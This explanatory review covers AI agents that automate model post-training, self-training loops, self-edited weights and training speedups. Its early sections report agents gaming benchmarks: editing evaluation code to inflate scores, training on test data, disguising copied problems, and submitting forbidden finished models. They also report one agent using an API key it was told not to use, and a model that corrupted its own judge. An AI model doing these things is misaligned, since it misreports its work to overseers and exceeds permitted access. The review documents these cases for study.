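In early trials of PostTrainBench, which used simpler instructions, a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added a judge, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex. The judge reads the code from each run and decides whether the tested agent trained its model on test data or used a forbidden model.

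Most agents mentioned the rules in their working notes, but several broke them anyway. The judge raised 23 flags for training on test data against five of the agents added later in the study. In 84 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags, eight of them on HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four benchmarks, and MiniMax M2.5 broke them on GPQA and BFCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

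Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions as training data, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version and wrote in the script that its own attempts had produced garbage. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data. In one case it added "_custom" to the function names but left the logic and tests unchanged, which is hard to explain except as an attempt to hide the copying.

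Other cases are less clear. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training data aimed at those failures. Zeng and colleagues did something similar in *EvalTree*, but they measured the gain on problems they had not used for the diagnosis, while Opus 4.6 diagnosed and scored its model on the same questions. Opus 4.6 also used a public coding dataset, perhaps without knowing that it contains problems derived from HumanEval.

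One agent misused an API key, probably by accident. An API key is a password that lets a program use a company's models at the owner's expense. The scoring script needed an OpenAI key for the benchmarks that GPT-5-mini judged, so the key was on the machine, with an instruction not to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours into a run on creative writing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues found one such case and think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. If so, a scaffold that repeated the rules might prevent this kind of memory failure in long tasks.

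PostTrainBench also suggests that more capable agents break the rules more, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence is thin, because Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags. A judge that reads code can also miss contamination hidden in a downloaded dataset, or raise false alarms, so the true counts could be higher or lower.

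### Giving agents a better workbench

A checklist would catch many of the failures described above. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) builds something like that checklist into the scaffold. Before training, the agent has to look at how the benchmark presents its questions and check that its training data matches. It must use one fixed training program, update all the weights, and do a small trial before a long run. After each round, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and classifies the failures as problems of data, training or formatting. It then writes a log entry and sets a goal for the next round.

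With GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold, this raised the PostTrainBench average from 23.21% to 26.94%. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more, from 12.13% to 19.58%. Both tests used an Nvidia H20 instead of the original benchmark's H100, so the fair comparison is with Yu and colleagues' own baselines. GPT-5.4's gain of under four points isn't large, given that its average varied by 2.4 points between repeated runs in Rank's experiments, but it also improved in the OpenCode scaffold.

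Yu and colleagues then removed one part of the interface at a time, with GPT-5.4 training Qwen3-4B. The full version scored 32.6%. The score fell to 29.1% without the data rules, 24.1% without the log and planning, 24.0% without the evaluation rules, and 20.2% without the training rules. The last three are below the 26.7% that the agent scored with no interface. Either the parts depend on each other, so that a partial set is worse than none, or the scores on a single target model are noisy. Removing the evaluation rules had a clearer effect on failures, raising the share of evaluation commands that failed from 7.6% to 22.8%.

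So agents fell short partly because they lacked practical know-how, which people could supply in writing. The improved score is therefore partly the result of people's work.

### Scores since March 2026

Scores have kept rising. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.6 took first place on 19 February 2026, and Opus 4.7 replaced it on 24 April. The best agent in the version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, scored 27.9%. Version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in July, has stronger defences against reward hacking. Gao and colleagues reported in November that official scores on that version include 27.2% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Opus 4.8.

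Agents have therefore passed the 30% that Rank and colleagues expected to be easy. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest among the models they ran, with 36.4%. In 10 of its 28 tasks it used distillation, having a larger model (the teacher) write answers and training the small one on them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used distillation, while Claude Fable 5 used it on the health and creative writing benchmarks, where a program can't check the answers and a good teacher is especially valuable. The rules permit distillation from another model on the same machine, but points gained from a larger teacher are weak evidence about self-improvement, because an agent working on its own underlying model has no such teacher.

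In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a model to be better at post-training. They turned datasets from published research into 281 practice tasks, had leading models attempt them with extra guidance, and kept records of 324 sessions in which the agent avoided the usual mistakes and ended with a better model. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, on those records. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, compared with 27.8% for GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. The conditions were somewhat easier than the official ones in one respect, because the researchers had already downloaded useful datasets, including ones that other agents had chosen in published runs.

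Much of the gain came from the model becoming more reliable. Before the fine-tuning, it completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 tasks and improved the target in 11. Afterwards, it completed at least one run in all 28 and improved the target in 26. It remained weak on AIME because the leading models had rarely succeeded at hard mathematics in the practice tasks, so it had few good records to learn from.

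Yu and colleagues had written know-how into a scaffold, whereas this experiment put similar know-how into the weights of the agent's own underlying model. The trained model then worked on target models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. Gao and colleagues did not have it train its own successor, and they name that as the next thing to try.

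## Loops that train a model over several rounds

PostTrainBench gives an agent one ten-hour attempt at each task and carries nothing over to the next. Other systems run for several rounds, and each round starts with something the previous one produced, such as written lessons, new weights or a better judge. Whether improvements accumulate over the rounds depends largely on how the system evaluates its work.

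### How a model can learn from its own answers

Training a model on its own output can help if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them, even though the output contains only what the model can already produce.

Suppose a model answers the same problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then checks each answer, accepting 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. Fine-tuning on those 48 answers makes the model more likely to answer correctly next time. A checker no better than chance might accept half of all the answers, 20 right and 30 wrong. The share of right answers would stay at 40%, so fine-tuning on them would not make the model more likely to answer correctly.

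The example uses one problem because, with 100 different problems, the checker could reach 75% by accepting mostly answers to the easy ones. The model would then learn little, since it would be training on problems it can already solve.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the 35-point difference the generation-verification gap:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the model that checks them, and *J* is the average score. *f*[*g*] stands for *f*'s answers after *g*'s verdicts have determined how much each one counts (in the example, 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected). In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The gain from one round of training then has a lower limit:

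*J*(*f*ₜ₊₁) − *J*(*f*ₜ) ≥ gap(*f*ₜ, *g*) − ε

The training error, ε, is the most the trained model's score can differ from the score of the filtered answers. If the example model scores within 5 points of 75% after training, it gains at least 30 points. The gap is positive whenever the checker's verdicts correlate with correctness on every problem, so even a poor checker is enough if it beats chance. As with GRPO, the answers also have to vary.

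The checker can be as simple as a majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model answers each problem many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. On three of the test datasets, this majority answer was right more often than a single answer.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of pretrained models, sampling 128 answers to each problem. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no positive gap on school arithmetic and competition mathematics, although they solved some of the problems. In larger models, with some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement (35 points out of 60 in the example) grew steadily with the computing used in pretraining. Most models could not improve themselves at retrieving information, perhaps because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. *The Future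 of Facts* (2026) finds a gap for facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to them in training.

The gap also fell to zero within a few rounds, as quickly in large models as in small ones. The example suggests why. After the first round, the model's remaining mistakes are like the 12 that the checker accepted. If the checker accepts them again, the second round filters out nothing and the model stays at 75%. If the checker's errors were random each time, the model would reach 93% in the second round, but models tend to misjudge their own work in consistent ways.

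### When repeated self-training makes a model worse

A model trained repeatedly on its own unchecked output can deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), errors from earlier rounds can persist through later ones. Rare features are especially likely to be lost. If one text in 100 contains a certain construction, a random sample of 100 texts will miss it 37% of the time, and the next model will have no example to learn it from.

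*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that training rounds without a check reduce the structural richness of a model's language. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured repetition with Self-BLEU, a score that rises as a model's outputs become more alike. Without a check, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.64. In Song and colleagues' experiments, answers became less diverse over the rounds even though the model checked and filtered them. Checking only the final answer also lets through correct answers reached by wrong reasoning, and training on those teaches bad reasoning.

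A model can also corrupt its own checker. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the same model writes and judges answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those it approves. The model can get more reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Without safeguards, it ended up approving almost everything, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

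### Four rounds with Nemotron

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) entered an autonomous system from Amazon in a public competition, the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, where the system could compare its own measurements with an outside score. Every entrant started with the same model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion weights, and tried to make it better at puzzles that require working out a hidden rule, such as how one string of bits turns into another.

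People first wrote and tested the complete training and evaluation code. In each round, eight agents each started with a fresh copy. One reran the baseline to measure how much scores vary by chance, while the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule. They edited the code, ran the training on a cluster of chips, fixed whatever broke, and wrote up the results. A "collector" agent combined the eight write-ups with the latest public leaderboard scores. A "meta agent" then rewrote the search policy, a document listing which settings the next eight agents should start from, what they should explore and what they should avoid. People had also written a "constitution" of rules for the meta agent, which it couldn't edit.

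Every round started again from the original model and code, not from the previous round's winning versions, which kept results from different rounds comparable. Only the search policy carried lessons from one round to the next. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that passed unfinished work to each other, as a human team might, but abandoned that design because unintended changes built up along with the intended ones.

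| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Code written by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combining the improvements and measuring noise |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Raising the development score, especially on equations |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalancing the data to raise the leaderboard score |

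The campaign took several weeks, with no human intervention after the initial code. On 1 June 2026 its score of 0.86 ranked 8th of roughly 4,000 entries, and the top human entry had 0.87. The system read the leaderboard after every round and used it to choose what to try next, so the score was not strictly held-out, although Shi and colleagues describe it that way. The final ranking used a private leaderboard, according to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, and one entrant fell from second on the public leaderboard to sixth on the private one. Resubmitting could also move a score by a few points. The one-point difference from the top human entry therefore means little, although the rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is harder to attribute to luck.

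The same system has also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights. There were no human results to compare these runs with, so they show only that the system can work on models that large.

### How the agents found that their score was misleading

For two rounds, the development score and the leaderboard score rose together. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equations, the puzzle type that looked weakest, where development accuracy had long been stuck at about 0.65. They raised it to as much as 0.82, and the overall development score reached 0.93 to 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

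The agents then tried the opposite and gave equations less weight in training. The development score on equations fell but the leaderboard score did not, so equations were evidently not holding the model back on the leaderboard.

In its next policy, the meta agent stopped asking for higher development scores and instead asked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. These included rebalancing puzzle types that took up too much of the training data, and reweighting the development score before using it to choose between saved versions of the model. The development score dropped to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

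Shi and colleagues argue that this was discovery and not only optimisation, because the system "changed what counted as evidence". Their argument is reasonable for the equations. Nobody had told the agents that this puzzle type would be a false lead, and they found out by testing changes in both directions, as a careful researcher would. The eight-point gap between the two scores in round 3 was also much too large to be noise.

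However, the standard of evidence did not change. Under the constitution, the leaderboard was already the authority, and the meta agent had to monitor the gap between the two scores and change direction if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. The meta agent applied those rules to a case its designers had prepared it for. Human competitors learned much the same lesson, since NVIDIA's advice from the competition includes measuring each puzzle type separately and not trusting a single average. It isn't clear that the new policy helped much, because it raised the leaderboard score by one point, and resubmitting can shift a score by more than that. The agents' diagnosis was sound and went beyond tuning settings, but they didn't invent a new way to judge their work. A stronger test would remove those rules and check whether the agents still stopped relying on the development score. It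 would also need repeating, because this evidence comes from a single campaign.

Round 3 would have looked like the best round by far without the leaderboard. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system with a second score built in. Four agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 spend 104 hours post-training a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, and every development test has a separate test as a check. For example, the system uses coding problems from 2024 for development and problems from 2025 for the check.

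### MASS: one model as worker, planner and judge

Unlike competition puzzles, open-ended research projects usually don't have right answers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on such projects using a method called MASS. The model does the work, plans how copies of itself should divide it, and judges the results.

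1. The model writes a plan for a project. The plan lists several subagents (copies of the model with narrower jobs), their instructions, what each must report back, and the order in which they work.
2. The copies carry out the plan. The model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan.
3. After about ten revisions, the copies carry out the best plan 18 times. The model compares the results in pairs, ranks them, and keeps the records of the top 15.
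4. The researchers delete the plan from those records and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to organise the work without being given a plan.
5. The new model takes over all three jobs for the next cycle.

This is a closed loop, unlike the Nemotron system, in which the agents' own underlying model never learned anything from the campaign.

GPT-5.5 wrote the projects, such as testing a share-trading strategy on past prices. Eight of them supplied 119 training records for the first cycle, and three others served as tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results as outside judges, and the model never saw their verdicts. On the test projects, the model won 53.9% of comparisons with the original after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Its own verdicts also became more reliable, agreeing with the outside judges 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two.

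That improvement in judging is somewhat surprising, because the training records contained only project work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce solutions barely improved its ability to detect errors, while training it to check solutions improved that ability a lot. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the better of two finished projects can be much easier than finding a mistake in a line of reasoning.

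On public benchmarks, the results were mixed:

| Benchmark | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (share of requirements met) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (1 = best human result) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% solved) | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
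| SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Lee and colleagues' main claim is that the score per output token (a word or word fragment) rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the first four benchmarks, which test research and data analysis. This ratio can rise because the score rises or the model writes less. On DSBench the score rose by only 2%, so most of the gain there must come from shorter output. Scores fell slightly on the last two benchmarks, which test general programming.

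Much of the improvement on MLR-Bench, where the agent has to propose an idea, run experiments and write a paper, came from completing more papers. The original model delivered a paper in 31 of 60 attempts and the final model in 50. A missing paper scores zero, so delivering more papers raises the average even if none is better. The average score of the delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, but this doesn't prove a decline in quality, because the papers that only the final model completed may have been on harder tasks. The model never called a subagent in these attempts, so teamwork can't explain the gain.

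### What the MASS controls show

In the first of two kinds of control, the researchers told both the original model and the model from the first cycle to form a team of specialists, without giving either a plan. The trained model won 53.5% of comparisons, down from 62.4% when neither received the instruction. So a good part of the first cycle's gain came from the model delegating work without being told to, which the original model could already do when instructed. With the instruction, the original delegated in all 110 attempts. Without it, the original delegated in 1 of 110 attempts, compared with 48 after one cycle and 87 after two.

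The second kind of control tested whether records of teamwork make better training data than records of a model working alone. Lee and colleagues trained one model on 290 solo records, and it won 64.0% of comparisons with the original. The MASS model won 68.3% on the same five projects after processing about a third less training data. But its records came from eight projects, while the solo records came from four, so the difference isn't purely due to teamwork. Only one of the five projects was new to both kinds of model. On that project, the MASS model and a model trained on 78 solo records each won 48.3% of comparisons, so neither beat the original.

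Individual runs were also erratic. In one case, two runs used the same plan and random seed. The outside judges unanimously preferred the first run's work to the original model's, while the second run got stuck repeating a command and lost every comparison.

The trained model took over all three jobs in the second cycle, and the next model beat it in 60.8% of comparisons. This shows that the loop can close, but two cycles are too few to show a trend. The win rates of 53.9% and then 69.9% are weak evidence of acceleration because there were only three test projects, and after the first cycle the model won fewer than half of its comparisons on two of them. The second gain might come from better planning and judging, as recursive self-improvement requires, or from more training on the same eight projects. Having the original model prepare the data for the second cycle would help separate these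 explanations. Song and colleagues found that gains from self-checking ran out after a handful of rounds, so a loop that stops after two may not have reached that point.

### Models that edit their own weights

In all of these systems, a training algorithm changes the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the algorithm and has the model write the changes itself, which the paper calls self-rewriting. The model gets its graded answers to a set of practice mathematics problems, and a Python session in which it can read and replace its own weights. It can run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal activity. The software blocks any attempt at ordinary training.

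Qwen3.5-27B often failed because it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer before finishing. In one case it repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered. Its best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer (a layer that keeps a running summary of the text so far). Fewer answers then reached the limit, which seems to be the main reason accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

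That edit came from the last of eight sessions. The model withdrew its changes in five sessions and submitted edits in the other three, each better than the one before. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three unrelated attempts would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

Smaller models from the same family did much worse with the same tools. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and 90% of its code failed to run. The one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights, and its accuracy fell to zero in its own tests. It tried more edits, which also failed, and then withdrew them. The model with 9 billion also added noise but submitted the result, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That fits the data, but the evidence comes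 from one family of models and, for each smaller model, one session on its own weights.

In a separate test, the 27-billion-parameter model repaired a copy of itself after the researchers had overwritten part of one layer with noise. It traced the fault to a matrix containing a weight 1,397 times the typical size, then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 healthy ones. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

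In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let edits build on each other. In each of five generations, Qwen3.8-27B wrote eight candidate edits to its weights. The system scored them on 500 hidden problems, with four answers per problem, and kept the best one if it beat the current model. The edited model then wrote the next set. The score on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations and none in the fifth. The third gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000, which could easily be luck. Repeatedly choosing the best of eight on the same problems also favours lucky edits. On a separate set of 500 problems not used to choose edits, the gain was smaller, from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

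### Predicting which changes will work

It is expensive to teach a model which changes to a training recipe are worth trying, because each change needs its own training run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that teaching this by reinforcement learning would take about 25,600 proposals. If testing each one meant training a small model for 45 chip-hours, the process would cost over $16 million.

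Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of those runs with predictions. A proposer model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to how another language model is trained from scratch. A predictor model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reads the results of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each suggestion would help. Reinforcement learning then makes the proposer more likely to suggest changes with high predicted gains. At three points, the system tests the suggestions with the highest predictions, using another 100 real training runs in total, and adds the results to the predictor's records.

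The real runs are necessary because training pushes the proposer towards whatever the predictor overrates. For example, the predictor rated a change to the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) as helpful for NanoChat, a small open model, when it was harmful. When the predictor received no new results, the share of the proposer's NanoChat suggestions involving such changes grew from 30% to 79%. With the first batch of new results, it fell to 8%. Without new results, the predictor's overall accuracy at picking the better of two proposals also fell, from 72% to 37% by the end of a longer training run, at which point the training was favouring the worse proposals. With regular new results, accuracy was still 61%.

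The choice of proposals to test also mattered. When Lin and colleagues used the same number of real runs to test randomly chosen proposals, the proposer's average gain fell by more than a third. Testing the proposals with the highest predictions exposes the errors that training would otherwise reinforce.

Lin and colleagues then ran real training to test the proposer's suggestions on tasks it had not seen. They measured improvement in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts new text (lower is better). For models that write text one word at a time, LM2LM's suggestions reduced bits per byte by 0.017 on average. GPT-6 Sol's suggestions reduced it by 0.0065, and giving GPT-6 Sol the results of 300 real experiments did not help. The untrained proposer's suggestions made the models worse on average. LM2LM beat the version of GPT-6 Sol that had those results in only 51.7% of cases,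 so its higher average comes from larger gains rather than more frequent wins. About 39% of LM2LM's suggestions still made the models worse, down from 70% before training.

LM2LM therefore improves part of the research judgment that agents often lack, at least for single suggestions. Lin and colleagues didn't test it over a whole research project or on post-training, and the proposer never suggested changes to its own training.

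## Agents that make training faster

LM2LM's best suggestions produced a better model. An agent can also speed up training without changing the resulting model, and Google has already used an agent this way on its own leading models.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs to raise a score. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

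1. It picks an earlier version from a database as the parent, and several others as inspiration.
2. A Gemini model reads these versions with their scores and writes an edit to the parent.
3. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. Quick tests come first, so that broken versions waste little computing time.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score.

Later versions build on good earlier ones, as in evolution, and the database keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplied many of the edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

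One program the system rewrote was a rule used in training Gemini. Much of training is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. These don't fit into the small, fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic units, so the code multiplies them in blocks, or tiles. Small tiles waste time moving data, and tiles that are too large don't fit. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip, and Google's engineers had written the original rule for choosing it.

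AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing up matrix multiplications, timing each candidate on Google's own AI chips. The matrix shapes came from real use, with half used for the search and half held out for testing. Because the rule determines only how the code divides the work, a bad candidate could be slow but couldn't give wrong answers.

Google adopted the winning rule, which made the multiplication routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while the same work by hand takes several months according to the paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

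### Amdahl's law

The difference between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a routine takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

The term 1 − *p* is the time spent on everything else, which stays the same. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast needs only 81% of its old time, a saving of 19%. For this to save 1% of the total, the routine must have taken up about 5% of the total to begin with. (If the 23% refers to time saved, the share is slightly over 4%.)

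In a training run of 100 days, the routine takes about five days, and the new rule reduces that to about four. Even an infinitely fast version would save only five days. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8 days, less than the first, because it would apply to four days instead of five.

An agent therefore needs to speed up many routines, or find one that affects everything. AlphaEvolve came closer to the second with a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which is a smaller percentage than AlphaEvolve's reduction in Gemini's training time, but of a much larger total.

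The Gemini result is closer to self-improvement than most in this field, because Gemini models sped up the training of Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger underlying model, so a later Gemini could find further savings. But a 1% saving contributes little to the next round, and a faster multiplication routine does not make the next model better at engineering.

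Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. By Amdahl's law, the changes must have affected at least half of the original training time, so Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's. The update contains no new figure for Gemini's training. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that Google had opened the system to all its cloud customers.

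### Karpathy's autoresearch

Unlike Gemini, which few people can experiment on, small models are open to anyone with a single powerful chip. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, an open project for training small chat models. Its leaderboard ranks training recipes by how long they take to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a collection of language tests called CORE. GPT-2 originally took 168 hours to train. The nanochat record fell from 3.04 hours in late January 2026 to 2.02 hours by early March.

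In March, Karpathy had an agent work on the training recipe, using a setup he called autoresearch. The agent can edit one file, which contains the model and the training code. It makes a change, trains for five minutes, and measures bits per byte on text the model hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. Karpathy edited only the agent's instructions.

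He left the agent running for about two days on a 12-layer version of the model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer version, cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%.

Some of the 20 changes corrected oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each word draws on earlier ones. Other gains come from ordinary tuning. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* (Naihin and Fallah, 2026) breaks down an autoresearch run of 126 experiments that lowered bits per byte from 0.998 to 0.970. The largest gain, 0.012, came from halving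 the batch (the amount of text the model processes before each update), which allowed more updates in five minutes.

A second round cut the record again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said in a Hacker News comment that he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a similar project. It came back with more tuning and also new code for the model's architecture, some of which helped. The ideas behind these changes, however, had already been worked out by people elsewhere.

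### The NanoGPT speedrun

Modded-nanogpt hosts the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by the programmer Keller Jordan. Entrants train a model with 124 million weights on web text until its loss, a measure of prediction error, falls to 3.28. On the main track, the fastest time on eight H100 chips wins. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. This long history makes the contest useful for comparing agents with people.

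Early agents struggled even to copy the human records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce each of 19 record improvements when given the code for the previous record. The best agents recovered less than half of the human speedup. By March 2026, four new records had each been credited to an AI agent and a person. METR rated the ideas behind these records as shallow to moderate, although one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR also notes that four records are too few to judge by, and that they look much like recent human ones. It is not known how many failed attempts came before them or how much the people helped.

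Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a much larger test on another track of the contest, where entrants can change only the optimiser, its schedule, the starting weights and a few settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. When the test began, the standard recipe needed 3,500 steps and the best public record was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's archive of the runs, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*.

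Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. GPT-5.5's best was 2,950 steps.

The agents had human help. People kept setting new records during the two weeks, and the agents could read them. Claude's winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of the contest's standard optimiser that a human entrant had published. Claude found it only because Prime Intellect's staff had restarted the run and it looked at the public entries again. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it was stuck on.

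In another test, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents were good at combining methods but poor at removing ones that no longer helped. A thorough round of removing components and retuning the rest took about 20 steps off Claude's record, a third of its final lead over people.

### The speedrun without the internet

In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the test with 18 models and no internet access, so the agents couldn't copy new entries. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs of up to eight days, each on eight H200 chips. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss. The best human entry reportedly needed 2,600, though the contest had not yet accepted it. To set a record, an agent had to run its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points. The average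 loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries.

| Underlying model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human entry closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could draw on the public entries, so much of that result probably came from other people's ideas. The comparison with August is rough, because GPT-5.5's best run that month lasted only about a day. Fable 5, by contrast, reached 2,726 steps, which would have beaten every human and agent result from May by a wide margin. It did so without access to the entries published since then, though some of the ideas may have been in its training data.

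Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. The ranking between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is therefore not meaningful, but Fable 5's lead is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas but differed mainly in how well they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an approach after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the training recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a record with a setting it had previously given up on, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

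No run produced a fundamentally new method. This may matter less than it seems for cutting training time, because human entrants also relied mostly on existing ideas. METR estimates that ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries sped up the main track by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the total speedup of 31. An agent that could only find and combine known methods could still have achieved most of this speedup. But it would depend on ideas from elsewhere, and a closed loop would eventually have to produce its own.

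### Anthropic's training-speed test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

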